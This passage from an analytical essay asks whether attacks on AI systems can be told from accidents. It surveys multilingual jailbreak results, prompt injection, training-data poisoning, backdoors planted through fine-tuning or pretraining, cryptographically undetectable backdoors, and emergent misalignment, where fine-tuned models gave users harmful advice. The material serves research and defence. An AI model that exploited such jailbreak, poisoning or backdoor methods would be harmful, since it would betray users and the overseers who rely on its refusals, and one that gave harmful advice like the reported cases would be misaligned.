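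Objects that look like traffic lights or road signs are common along roads. In *Tesla's Full Self-Driving tech keeps getting fooled by the moon*, Levin describes Teslas that mistook a low yellow moon for a traffic light, stopped for a picture of a stop sign on a billboard, and slowed down for a Burger King sign. The AI Incident Database entry *Tesla's Autopilot Misidentified the Moon as Yellow Stop Light* lists the intent as "Unintentional", which is clearly correct for the moon.

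The Burger King sign is a less clear case. According to Electrek's *Tesla Autopilot confuses Burger King for stop signs*, the company turned a car's misreading of its sign into an advertisement, offering free burgers to drivers who posted pictures of their cars making the same mistake. None of the drivers who posted had reproduced it. A driver who did would have chosen the input to make the system fail, as an attacker does, but the camera would have recorded the same unaltered sign that misled the first car by accident.

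Cars on sale today also often get speed limits wrong without being attacked. Autocar's *Call for action as speed limit assist tech fails real-world tests* reports tests of three cars by Thatcham Research, a British organisation that assesses vehicles. The best car displayed the wrong limit at about one in ten speed limit changes, and the worst at about one in four. All three sometimes displayed limits that don't exist in Britain, such as 100 mph. These systems can use cameras, satellite navigation and stored maps, so a wrong limit may not come from a misread sign. WCBI's *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis after some vehicles entered freeway construction zones* (2026) reports a recall of nearly 3,900 robotaxis whose software had repeatedly failed to recognise closed ramps and roadworks.

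Most published attacks failed on the cars that Wang and colleagues tested, while Thatcham's cars regularly made mistakes with no attacker present. An investigator who knows only that a car got a speed limit wrong should therefore guess that it was an accident. That guess will usually be right, but it doesn't help find the rare attack that a security team would want to know about.

### The same words from different people

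Text might seem easier to judge than pictures, because a user's wording often reveals a purpose. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tested models with 315 harmful requests in English, which native speakers translated into nine other languages. In the "unintentional" setting, they sent each request by itself, as someone who happened to speak Bengali or Swahili might. In the "intentional" setting, they added a popular English jailbreak text from a public website. The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers.

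| Language of the request | ChatGPT, request alone | GPT-4, request alone | ChatGPT, with jailbreak text | GPT-4, with jailbreak text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63 | 0.95 | 72.06 | 28.25 |
| Average of nine other languages | 10.19 | 5.96 | 80.92 | 40.71 |

Developers had focused their safety training on English. When requests were sent alone in languages with little text on the internet, ChatGPT gave unsafe responses 14.92 percent of the time and GPT-4 did so 10.16 percent of the time, about three times their rates for the languages other than English with the most text online.

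A filter can easily recognise the jailbreak text by searching for the version on the website. The translated request is much harder to recognise, because a Bengali speaker asking in her own language and an attacker who has machine-translated an English request can send exactly the same words. The label "unintentional" is slightly generous, since it describes only the choice of language, and many of the requests came from exercises in which people were trying to make a model misbehave.

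Deng and colleagues also simulated an attacker who tries all nine languages and needs only one unsafe answer. Trying every language raised the success rate to 44.76 percent for ChatGPT and 27.30 percent for GPT-4, without any jailbreak text. The increase is again the gap between average-case and worst-case error, here across languages. An innocent person might have sent any one of these prompts, and only the full series looks like an attack.

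Those percentages are for models from 2023, but jailbreaks are still hard to recognize. *One Jailbreak, Many Tongues* (2026) describes the boundary between jailbreaks and harmless prompts as "often more ambiguous" in languages with few labelled examples. It provides a new dataset for developing detectors, with 2,232 harmless prompts and 1,239 jailbreaks in eleven languages.

Long conversations create a similar ambiguity. In August 2025, when the parents of a teenager named Adam Raine sued OpenAI, the company said its safeguards can be less reliable in long conversations than in short ones. An attacker can prolong a conversation to weaken the safeguards, but a lonely or distressed user may also talk to a chatbot for hours without knowing that this affects them.

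### Instructions and data in one prompt

With prompt injection, the question is whether a piece of text is an instruction. The model receives the application's instructions and any document in a single prompt. Developers can put markers around the document and train the model to ignore instructions between them. But the markers are part of the same text, and training only makes the model tend to ignore those instructions.

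Prompt injection resembles an older attack on databases, in which attackers typed commands into web forms and the database ran them as if the programmer had written them. Programmers can prevent that attack by sending the command and the user's text separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre warned in December 2025 that prompt injection may never be prevented as completely, because current language models enforce no boundary between instructions and data within a prompt.

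The wording of an instruction may give nothing away either. Siu, He and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security*, use the example of a command to delete a particular file. It is routine if the user of an AI assistant is clearing out old files, and an attack if it comes from a web page that the assistant happens to read. They argue that a security check has to establish four things:

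- whether the instruction comes from someone with authority to give it
- whether the assistant is pursuing a task that the user authorised
- whether each action serves that task
- whether information goes only where it is allowed to go

None of these can be determined from the command alone. Some of the information is easy to record, such as which website a text came from, but it is harder to find out which part of a long input led the model to act. Siu and colleagues present their checks as an ideal for real defences to approximate.

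Even perfect checks would not reveal intent. Under their definition, an indirect prompt injection attack occurs when an assistant follows instructions from an unauthorised source and the result doesn't serve the user's task. The email that ended "please forward this to the whole team" was written by one colleague to another. If an assistant forwards it against its owner's wishes, the event meets both conditions, and the colleague has carried out an "attack" without knowing it. The check would correctly detect that the assistant had obeyed the wrong text, but somebody would still have to ask the colleague whether they meant harm.

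### Traces and repeated attempts

People who keep safety and security separate can accept all of this and still reasonably defend the distinction, because they don't need to recognise every attack from a single input. Real attackers often use tools that leave traces, and usually have to try more than once.

A program that searches for jailbreaks may produce a string of characters that nobody would type, and a filter can flag text that is very unlikely in ordinary language. Similarly, a program that alters an image may leave faint patterns that a camera would not produce. Many other attackers copy public jailbreaks, like the one Deng and colleagues used. Filters for these traces won't stop a careful attacker, but they may catch many careless ones, and a company can sensibly send those cases to its security team.

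Repeated attempts are stronger evidence than a single prompt. Suppose a filter catches every attack but also flags 1 percent of innocent prompts, and one prompt in 10,000 is an attack. The filter will raise about 100 false alarms for every real one, so a single flag is weak evidence of an attack. But if flags are independent, the chance that an innocent user who sends twenty prompts will be flagged five or more times is about 1 in 730,000. A company that finds five flags in one account therefore has much better grounds for suspicion than any one prompt could provide. The company might also catch someone who sends the same request in nine languages this way.

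That calculation depends heavily on the assumption of independence, but a nurse who asks about overdoses all day may set off the filter repeatedly, and so may a Bengali speaker if the filter handles Bengali badly. People also rephrase a question when they think the chatbot has misunderstood it. An account history can show that a user kept trying after a refusal, which often reveals intent, but someone still has to work out what the user was trying to do.

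Some attackers have no account history to examine. The person with the stickers has no account with the carmaker, and whoever wrote a malicious web page has none with the company whose assistant reads it. An attacker can also practise in private. Wang and colleagues prepared their attacks on publicly available models, so they showed the cars they tested only the finished signs.

### Why detectors do not escape the problem

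Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that when an input has been altered only slightly, detecting that something is wrong with it is barely easier than getting the right answer.

Tramèr considers a detector that either labels a picture or rejects it. The detector is robust at distance $\varepsilon$ if it labels the original picture correctly and, for every altered version within $\varepsilon$, either gives the correct label or rejects it. One can turn any such detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at distance $\varepsilon/2$.

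The construction is short. Let $x$ be the original picture and $\hat{x}$ an altered version at most $\varepsilon/2$ away. If the detector labels $\hat{x}$, the classifier uses that label. If the detector rejects $\hat{x}$, the classifier searches all pictures within $\varepsilon/2$ of $\hat{x}$ for one that the detector accepts. There must be one, because $x$ itself is close enough. Call whatever picture the search finds $x'$. By the triangle inequality,

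$$d(x,x') \leq d(x,\hat{x}) + d(\hat{x},x') \leq \varepsilon/2 + \varepsilon/2 = \varepsilon$$

The picture $x'$ is therefore within the detector's range. Since the detector didn't reject $x'$, its label must be correct, and the classifier can use that label.

The search would take far too long to turn a good detector into a good everyday classifier in practice, but the result is useful for judging claims about detectors. In one of Tramèr's examples, a detector that is 90 percent robust at a certain distance implies a classifier that is 90 percent robust at half that distance, where the best known classifier managed about 79 percent. Tramèr found that 12 of 14 published detectors implied classifiers far better than any that existed. Researchers, including Tramèr, had already broken many of these defences completely.

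This is strong evidence against relying on statistical traces when the attacker can adapt. A detector may do well against earlier attacks, but to be robust in Tramèr's sense it has to withstand every alteration within range, including those designed to evade it. An attacker who knows which trace the detector looks for can search for an alteration that doesn't leave that trace.

The theorem does not affect the rest of the reply. It applies to single inputs, so it does not make it harder to notice that one account has tried the same request in nine languages, or that an instruction came from a stranger's web page. It also concerns errors, not motives. A detector could reject every misleading sign without telling the stickers from the leaf, and the car could slow down in either case. An investigator will get evidence about the person responsible, such as a fingerprint on a sticker or street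 camera footage, only after the car has gone through the junction.

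## Can poisoned training data be told from ordinary data?

A developer who suspects tampering with training data can study the data for weeks before using it, while a car approaching a junction has only moments to react. The developer can also look at all the data together, so a pattern that means nothing in one photograph may stand out across thousands. This helps the developer find odd patterns, but it doesn't show how they got there.

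Suppose a company wants a model that tells dogs from cats. Of its 10,000 pet photographs, 100 have a small mark in the corner, and all 100 show dogs and are labelled "dog". An attacker may have added the mark to ordinary dog photographs and slipped them into the collection, hoping that the same mark on a picture of a cat would later make the model answer "dog". Or the photographs may have come from a dog shelter whose camera stamps every picture. The pixels and labels are the same in both cases, so training produces the same model, with the same weakness. A detector that sees only the dataset therefore can't flag the attacker's photographs without also flagging the shelter's.

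A careless attacker would be easier to catch. If the marked photographs showed cats labeled "dog", anyone looking through them would notice 100 wrong labels. But wrong labels can also have innocent causes. The shelter's upload form might fill in "dog" by default, and staff might forget to change it for cats.

### Features and backdoors

In *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) argue that without assumptions about the data, nothing distinguishes a backdoor's trigger from any other feature. A feature is any pattern in the data that a model can use, such as pointed ears.

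They support this with examples. In one, they pasted computer-generated hats onto cats in ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and kept the correct labels. A model trained on these pictures was more likely to answer "cat" when a hat appeared in a picture of something else. In another, they found that adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model trained on unmodified ImageNet answer "tennis ball". The tennis ball fits the usual definition of a backdoor's trigger, although nobody put it in the training data to act as one.

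Every defence therefore has to assume something about the data or the attack, and each assumption can fail.

| What the defence assumes | When it fails |
|---|---|
| Poisoned examples look unlike the others inside the network | The attacker knows the defence and makes them look alike |
| The trigger is small or has a certain shape | The trigger is a large, natural object such as a hat |
| Poisoned examples don't help the model with clean ones | The attacker keeps the labels correct, so the examples do help |
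| Common features are enough for good accuracy | Many useful features are rare, so a model that ignores them does worse |

Khaddaj and colleagues propose a different assumption, that the trigger is the strongest feature in the dataset. Let $g(k)$ be the model's average score on pictures with a given feature when exactly $k$ of its training pictures have that feature. The strength of the feature is the gain from one more:

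$$s(k) = g(k+1) - g(k)$$

The pet company could estimate this for the corner mark by training many models, each on a random half of the photographs. Most halves would contain between 40 and 60 marked pictures, and the company could see how quickly the models' confidence in "dog" rises with the number of marked pictures. The actual method can be used without knowing about the mark. It estimates how much each training picture affects the model's answer on every other picture, then searches for a group of pictures that strongly raise one another's scores.

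The researchers tried this on eight attacks against CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, training 100,000 models for each. They usually removed the most suspicious tenth of the pictures and trained a new model on the rest. In one attack, which poisoned 5 percent of the data, the undefended model correctly classified only 10.67 percent of pictures with the trigger. The retrained model got 83.72 percent right, while accuracy on clean pictures fell from 86.23 to 84.64 percent. With an older defence, accuracy on pictures with the trigger was only 10.82 percent. The new method raised it above 83 percent for all eight attacks.

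In one setting, the random halves of the data contained so many poisoned pictures that a few more made no difference, so the trigger seemed to have no strength. Training each model on 30 percent of the data instead solved the problem. The researchers could spot the problem because they knew which pictures they had poisoned. A real defender would not know this and would have to try several sizes.

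This result suits a company that only wants to remove the weakness. The method would flag the shelter's photographs as readily as the attacker's, and Khaddaj and colleagues see no reason to prefer either if both give an attacker the same control. But strong features can also be useful. The researchers mention that adding a photograph of a rare dog breed quickly improves accuracy on that breed. If the pet company removed 1,000 pictures to get rid of the 100 marked ones, it would lose at least 900 others, perhaps including its only pictures of some breeds.

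### Huber's model of bad data

Statisticians worked on bad data long before anyone worried about backdoors. In 1964 Peter Huber proposed a model in which most records come from the population of interest and the rest may be anything at all. *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* (2019) defines it as drawing each record from the mixture

$$P_\varepsilon = (1-\varepsilon)P + \varepsilon Q$$

Here $P$ is the distribution of clean records, $\varepsilon$ is the share of bad ones, and $Q$ is the distribution of the bad records, which is arbitrary and unknown. Because the formula has no term for intent, $Q$ might describe records produced by a broken scale, a tired clerk or a saboteur.

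Suppose a vet has the weights of 10,000 dogs, which average 12 kg, but a clerk entered 100 typical dogs in grams instead of kilograms. The average of the records is then about 132. The median, the middle value when the records are in order, hardly moves. If $F(m)$ is the share of clean weights below the recorded median $m$, then $(1-\varepsilon)F(m) + \varepsilon q = 1/2$, where $q$ is the share of bad records below $m$. Since $q$ must lie between 0 and 1,

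$$\frac{1/2-\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon} \leq F(m) \leq \frac{1/2}{1-\varepsilon}$$

If 1 percent of the records are bad, the median stays between the 49.5th and 50.5th percentiles of the clean weights, apart from ordinary sampling error. This holds even if a saboteur typed in the worst possible numbers, so the vet can rely on the median without finding out who spoiled the records.

If the vet needs the average itself, they have to assume something about the clean data, as *How Hard Is Robust Mean Estimation?* explains. A practice can reject a weight of 500 kg if it treats only dogs, but not if it also treats horses. Such assumptions are harder to make for photographs, because researchers have almost no formal description of what a clean collection looks like.

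Huber's model leaves out an attacker's possible advantage over a source of ordinary error, such as a faulty scale: an attacker may be able to inspect the other records before producing a false one. *Distributionally Robust Optimization and Robust Statistics* (2024) compares Huber's model with a stronger one, in which an adversary first inspects the sample and then replaces up to a share $\varepsilon$ of it. In *Adaptive and oblivious statistical adversaries are equivalent*, Blanc and Valiant (2024) prove that a method that works against an adversary who can't see the sample will also work against one who can, provided the user collects a larger sample and runs the method on a random part of it. This works because the adversary can tailor the changes to the whole sample but doesn't know which part the method will use.

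Collecting the extra data may be impractical. The general bound grows with the fourth power of the original sample size, so a method that needs 1,000 records could need around a trillion, ignoring other factors. Blanc and Valiant also give a task for which some increase is unavoidable. To estimate how many of a million possible values occur in a population, a user needs roughly 1,000 records if the adversary deletes data without seeing it, but roughly a million if the adversary sees the data first. An attacker can be harder to deal with than a faulty scale, but only because of what the attacker knows. A well-meaning employee who deleted records after looking at them could cause the same problem.

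### Harmless data with harmful effects

Companies often adapt a finished chatbot by fine-tuning it, or training it further on a smaller set of examples. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues tested how this affects refusals. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2 on different datasets, then gave each model 330 harmful instructions from 11 categories of prohibited use. GPT-4 scored the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness. The table gives the percentage of answers with the worst score, before and after fine-tuning.

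| Data for fine-tuning | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful requests with harmful answers | 1.8 → 91.8 | 0.3 → 80.0 |
| 10 examples of total obedience, with no harmful content | 0 → 87.3 | 0 → 68.2 |
| Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions | 5.5 → 31.8 | 0.3 → 16.1 |
| Dolly, another such set | 4.5 → 23.9 | 0.6 → 12.1 |

The Alpaca and Dolly datasets are widely used to make models more helpful. A company that fine-tuned its customer service bot on Alpaca could weaken the bot's refusals without meaning to. Qi and colleagues point out that an attacker who knew this might deliberately look for the harmless dataset that did the most damage. If the attacker chose Alpaca, their training files would be identical to the company's, as in the example of the shelter's camera.

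The first two rows give some support to the view that poisoned data can be told from ordinary data. GPT-4 gave all 100 harmful examples its worst score, so a good filter could have stopped them, although OpenAI's moderation tool flagged only 21 percent of the harmful answers. None of the filters flagged the ten examples of obedience, but a person reading them might well be suspicious, since few honest customers want a chatbot that will obey anyone. The attacks also did much more damage than the ordinary data, so a sudden collapse in refusals is some evidence of an attack.

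In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on code with security flaws and reported an effect that researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model then gave users harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, including advice to electrocute themselves. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) reports that the effect didn't appear in the controls, which were trained on either secure code or insecure code presented as teaching material.

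The second control changed the purpose stated in the text, which the model could learn from, so it does not show that the intent of the person supplying the data matters. A developer who collected flawed code from beginners' websites, without recording why anyone had written it, might cause the same misbehaviour by accident.

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight models on thirteen datasets known to cause emergent misalignment. Twelve of the datasets had controls with the same prompts but good answers, and these controls produced almost no misalignment. Screening for bad answers therefore has some value, but it wouldn't catch everything, because data without malicious content can also cause misalignment. *Position* (2026), which calls for stronger evidence in research on misalignment, reports results from fine-tuning on unusual but harmless preferences. After training on aesthetic preferences,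 54 of 918 coherent answers counted as misaligned, and after training on toilet humour and similar preferences, 47 of 1,039 did. *Position* cautions that these answers might reflect generally weakened safeguards or a loss of ability.

Other research suggests that the effect is unstable. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that when a few good examples seemed to cure a misaligned model almost at once, the cure depended largely on the length of the answers. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) found that one selection of 5 percent of the bad data produced a misalignment rate of up to 60 percent, while another of the same size produced only 20 percent. If length and selection matter this much, a reader can't judge how much harm an example will do just from how bad it looks. That makes accidents harder to predict and lets a patient attacker choose potent examples that look mild.

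### A few hundred documents

An attacker needs to hide very little poison in a large dataset for the attack to work. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 language models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They added 100, 250 or 500 documents to the training data that taught a model to produce gibberish after a certain phrase. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than twenty times as much clean text as the smallest.

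Language models read text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens each, and the largest models trained on about 260 billion, so the poisoned share was

$$\varepsilon = \frac{250 \times 1{,}680}{260{,}000{,}000{,}000} \approx 0.0000016$$

or 0.00016 percent. In Huber's example, such a small share would leave the median almost exactly where it was. A language model can still learn the rule, presumably because none of the clean text teaches it anything different about that phrase. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. Souly and colleagues increased the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples and found that success still depended mainly on the number of poisoned ones.

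So few pages could also arise by accident. A single website with faulty software could easily publish 250 pages on which a standard phrase comes just before garbled text. Nothing in training would distinguish those pages from planted ones.

Anthropic, whose researchers took part, describes the result as applying to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Further training on clean text slowly weakened a related backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. The researchers didn't test whether their backdoors would survive the training that turns a language model into a chatbot.

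Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, did test this, with a more dangerous behaviour. They trained models of three sizes on 100 billion tokens, 0.1 percent of which were poisoned, then used only clean data to turn the models into agents that operate a computer. The backdoor made an agent run a command the attacker chose. When the trigger was an ordinary-looking file path, the largest model ran the command at least once in 32 attempts for 92.7 percent of the test requests, and the smallest did so for 13.1 percent. When the trigger was a rare string of symbols, the largest model did so for only 10.5 percent. Without a trigger, the models almost never ran the command, and they did as well as unpoisoned models on tests of ability.

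The most effective poisoned documents were also the hardest to filter. They stated the rule in ordinary prose, for instance as a note about a software update, and worked far better than imitation conversations, which succeeded on only 3.2 percent of requests that contained the file path. A filter would have to catch nearly all such documents. If an attacker planted 2,500 and the filter caught 90 percent, 250 would remain, which was enough for the simpler backdoor that Souly and colleagues studied.

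Unlike the shelter's photographs, these documents contained a clue. To be useful to an attacker, they had to direct the agent to a program the attacker controlled, and an investigator who found one of the documents could examine that program. This is a reason not to treat all poison as indistinguishable from ordinary data. An attacker who wants a specific harmful act usually has to put some trace of it in the data, even if finding that trace among billions of words is very hard.

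### Backdoors that need a key

Someone who trains a model for others can tamper with it in ways that a data supplier can't. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, imagine a bank that hires a company to build a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor, then charges applicants to learn which tiny changes to their details, such as the last digits of the amount requested, will guarantee approval.

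One version of this backdoor relies on digital signatures, which are numbers that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model checks the fine details of each application for a valid signature. If it finds one, it gives the answer the company wants, and otherwise it answers normally. Someone who lacks the key and can only submit applications and read the answers has no practical chance of finding even one that the backdoored model answers differently from the original. Seeing other people's altered applications doesn't help them forge a new one.

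The shelter's mark is very different because anyone who sees it can copy it. A faulty camera can stamp a mark on photographs by accident, but no fault will produce a lock that opens only with one company's key. Such a lock is the best evidence that some attacks have no innocent counterpart, and it is a reason to keep security as a separate field with its own expertise.

Inspecting training data, such as photographs or loan records, won't always reveal such attacks. In a second version, for certain simple networks, the company runs the correct training algorithm on the correct data and tampers only with the random numbers the algorithm uses. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe, no efficient test can detect this backdoor, even with full access to the model and its training data. They also write that backdoors made by poisoning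 data would probably not meet this strict standard of undetectability, because known statistical methods can pick up their traces.

Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, extend the idea to a class of deeper networks. In these, a fixed table of random numbers $A$ first condenses the input $x$ to a shorter list, $Ax$. A dishonest trainer chooses a secret pattern $z$ and draws $A$ so that $Az$ is almost zero. Then

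$$A(x+z) = Ax + Az \approx Ax$$

so the network gives nearly the same output for $x$ and $x+z$, although the two inputs may look very different. When the first step condenses the input heavily, even someone with unlimited computing power who can see every parameter has little chance of telling whether the trainer cheated.

This is because honestly trained networks of this kind have the same flaw. A table drawn at random also nearly erases some patterns, but finding one would take an impractical amount of computing. A dishonest trainer already knows such a pattern, and for these backdoors that knowledge may be the only difference between an attack and an accident. Bogdanov and colleagues add that in one of the earlier constructions by Goldwasser and colleagues, people without the key can efficiently find stronger alterations than the backdoor provides.

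These results are still some way from applying to the models people use. Bogdanov and colleagues require the first layer of their networks to stay random and unchanged. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Karbasi and colleagues (2024) also cover language models, but describe their constructions as purely theoretical.

### What the origin of data can show

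The pet company can investigate its marked photographs simply by calling the shelter. If the shelter says that it supplied them, and its camera puts the same mark on the next picture it takes, the company has good evidence from outside the dataset that the pattern is innocent.

Write $S$ for the dataset and $O$ for the records of its origin. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an attack are

$$\frac{P(\text{attack}\mid S,O)}{P(\text{shelter}\mid S,O)} = \frac{P(\text{attack})}{P(\text{shelter})} \times \frac{P(S\mid\text{attack})}{P(S\mid\text{shelter})} \times \frac{P(O\mid S,\text{attack})}{P(O\mid S,\text{shelter})}$$

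If an attack and an innocent source are equally likely to produce these photographs, the middle fraction is 1, and studying the photographs does not change the odds. Defences that rely on assumptions about the data in effect give that fraction another value. The last fraction depends on the records. Suppose the company starts with odds of an attack of 1 to 99, then finds that the 100 photographs came from 100 accounts, all opened on one afternoon. If half of attacks look like that but only one innocent case in 10,000 does, the last fraction is 5,000 and the odds of an attack become about 50 to 1. The figures are invented, but any large difference between the two rates would have a similar effect.

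Developers who train on the open web rarely have such good records, and poisoning web data can be cheap. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) cites an estimate of about $60 to poison 0.01 percent of LAION-400M, a dataset of images from the web. The estimate covers cases where the picture at a web address changes after the address was added to the dataset. A developer can detect the change by storing a digital fingerprint of each picture when listing it and checking the fingerprint after downloading. A mismatch shows that the picture has changed, but the developer still needs to know who controlled the address to tell an attack from a redesigned website.

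Hu and colleagues recommend preferring trusted sources and giving less weight to anonymous text. A developer could also limit how much any one source contributes. With a limit of 50 documents per source, an attacker who needed 250 would have to control five sources, and a single faulty website could not supply enough. The limit works against both attacks and accidents, as long as new sources aren't too easy to create. Even trusted sources can contain poisoned text, since anyone can edit Wikipedia and an attacker might work for a contractor that supplies examples. Hu and colleagues therefore also recommend checking agents' commands before they run.

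To guard against a dishonest trainer, a customer needs records of the training itself. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the trainer could prove it ran the agreed algorithm with random numbers the customer supplied. This would be expensive, and much harder to arrange when the customer is also paying for the trainer's expertise in choosing the algorithm.

The data's origin also matters legally. Article 15 of the EU AI Act puts deliberate poisoning under cybersecurity, so a provider couldn't tell from the marked photographs alone whether it had failed in its cybersecurity duties. But records of where data came from won't settle every case, because an attacker and an honest company can download Alpaca from the same website, and their files will have the same history. The provider of a fine-tuning service can test each model's refusals after training, whoever the customer is. This should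 reveal the kind of damage that Alpaca does, but it may miss a deliberate backdoor. Qi and colleagues trained one version of GPT-3.5 Turbo to drop its refusals only when a few secret words appeared. It gave the most harmful kind of answer to 4.2 percent of requests without those words, slightly below the model's rate before the Alpaca training, and to 63.3 percent of requests with them.

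## Can the risk of an attack be stated as a probability?

An engineer who can't separate attacks from accidents might instead add up the risk from every cause and check whether the total is tolerable. This works only if attacks have a probability, since Guide 51 defines risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity. Engineers can measure how often a type of sensor breaks, but attacks have no fixed rate because an attacker chooses whether, when and how to strike.

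### Failure rates and their targets

IEC 61508, the general standard for functional safety, defines four safety integrity levels, each limiting how often a safety function, such as an emergency brake, may fail dangerously. For functions in frequent or constant use, level 1 requires fewer than one dangerous failure per 100,000 hours, and level 4 fewer than one per 100 million.

To check a system against its limit, engineers add the rates of its parts, as Schneider Electric's *Average Frequency of Dangerous Failure* explains. Suppose an automatic brake depends on a sensor, a controller and a motor, with these dangerous failures per hour:

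$$\lambda = 2\times10^{-7} + 1\times10^{-7} + 4\times10^{-7} = 7\times10^{-7}$$

The total is about one failure in 1.4 million hours, which meets level 2. There is no obvious number to add to this total for an attacker who uses stickers. A draft of the standard's third edition, IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2025), keeps the tables of target rates but includes security requirements only in the hazard and risk analysis.

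The tolerable level is also open to dispute. Ladkin (2008), in *An Overview of IEC 61508 on E/E/PE Functional Safety*, points out that more than 5,000 people a year, about one in 15,000, were dying on German roads, and that people kept driving. By the standard's definition the roads were therefore safe, even though the police were campaigning to reduce the deaths. Once a society has settled on even a rough limit, anyone can compare the number of road deaths with it, but for attacks there is no estimate of the risk to compare.

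### One request in a million

Suppose a bank's chatbot moves money for customers, and the wording of one request in a million makes it take the money from a stranger's account. Customers who hit on such wording do so by chance. If the bank handles a billion requests a year, the expected number of wrong transfers is

$$Np = 1{,}000{,}000{,}000 \times 0.000001 = 1{,}000$$

If requests are independent, the actual number will almost always fall between 900 and 1,100, so the bank can budget for refunds.

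According to a table from the sensor maker Pepperl+Fuchs, the strictest level of IEC 61508 allows one dangerous failure in 10,000 demands, but only for functions that people need at most once a year. The bank's chatbot fails once in a million requests, but it handles so many that it makes a wrong transfer about every nine hours, a rate more than 10,000 times the hourly limit for level 1.

Now suppose a thief knows that the flaw exists but not which wording triggers it, and sends random requests of the ordinary kind. The chance of at least one success in $n$ tries is $1-(1-p)^n$, which reaches one half at

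$$n = \frac{\ln 2}{p} \approx 693{,}000$$

A request has a one-in-a-million chance of exploiting the flaw if the sender doesn't know the right wording, but a thief who knows that wording succeeds on the first try. The risk of an attack also depends on how many thieves there are and what they know, so neither figure is that risk.

Large-scale use narrows the difference between accidents and attacks. If thieves trigger the flaw $A$ times a year, they multiply the number of wrong transfers by

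$$\frac{Np + A}{Np} = 1 + \frac{A}{Np}$$

With 1,000 thefts, the expected number of wrong transfers at a small bank that handles a million requests a year rises from one to 1,001. At the large bank it only doubles, from 1,000 to 2,000. The large bank's customers run into the flaw every day, so its managers can't dismiss it as something only an attacker would find.

The formula makes the large bank look a little safer than it is, since a popular service probably attracts more thieves, and a thief can pick the richest account, whereas accidents aren't targeted. Accidents can also show customers how to rob the bank. If one in a hundred of those affected works out what happened, ten people learn how each year.

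### Ladkin on security risk

In *The Notion of Security Risk*, Ladkin argues that "probability" is the wrong word for part of this, and describes five levels a vulnerability passes through on its way to causing deliberate harm. At the first level nobody knows about the vulnerability, and the chance of harm is the rate in ordinary use, which for the bank is 1,000 cases a year. The chance stays the same when somebody learns that the vulnerability exists, and even when they learn what bad state the program enters, as long as they can't cause that state.

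The chance rises enormously at the fourth level, when an exploit exists. Harm then depends on whether someone with the motive, skill and access decides to use it. At the fifth level the exploit is already inside the system, and someone only has to activate it. Ladkin asks how probable it is that this person has just argued with a lover and wants to do some damage.

The lovers' quarrel is a weaker argument than it looks. Nobody can forecast one person's quarrel, but insurers price burglary without knowing any burglars, because the number of burglaries in a large city usually changes slowly. Ladkin's better argument is that the social factors can change a great deal while the system stays the same. For example, people can sell an exploit or give it away. A thief who posts the bank's wording can make many more attacks possible at once, which a burglar can't do by posting a message.

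Ladkin therefore proposes a "possibilistic" kind of security risk, which combines the severity of the harm with how few barriers the attacker still faces. If an attack requires changes inside the system, the attacker needs both an exploit and a way to install it, so strict isolation from networks can still protect a machine. An attack that uses only the service the system offers to everyone reaches the top of the scale as soon as an exploit exists.

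This scale suits a power station better than a chatbot. Jailbreaks use the service that a chatbot offers to everyone, so a model goes to the top of the scale once anybody has a working jailbreak, however long it took to find. The scale also doesn't help a manager choose between work on snow and work on stickers, because it gives no figure to compare with the number of collisions. Ladkin suggests grading exploits by how hard they are to use, but he treats the difficulty of inventing one as secondary, since other people can use it once it exists.

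### Forecasts from small tests

Before launch, the bank wouldn't know that its chatbot fails once in a million requests. A test with 1,000 ordinary requests would miss the flaw 99.9 percent of the time. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million, the bank would need to run about three million requests without a failure.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, get more out of a small test. Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a request 9,999 times and then comply. Jones and colleagues estimate this chance for every request in the test, and then study how the highest chances grow as the number of requests increases. Let $Q(n)$ be the chance that only one request in $n$ reaches or exceeds. They found that, for large $n$, it roughly follows

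$$-\ln Q(n) = c\,n^{-k}$$

They fit the constants $c$ and $k$ to the ten most dangerous requests in the test, using extreme-value theory, the statistics of maxima such as record floods. Suppose the worst request in 100 has a 1 in 100,000 chance of getting a harmful answer, and the worst in 1,000 has a 1 in 10,000 chance. Each tenfold increase in requests then multiplies $-\ln Q$ by 0.8, so the forecast chance for the worst request in 100,000 is about 1 in 360.

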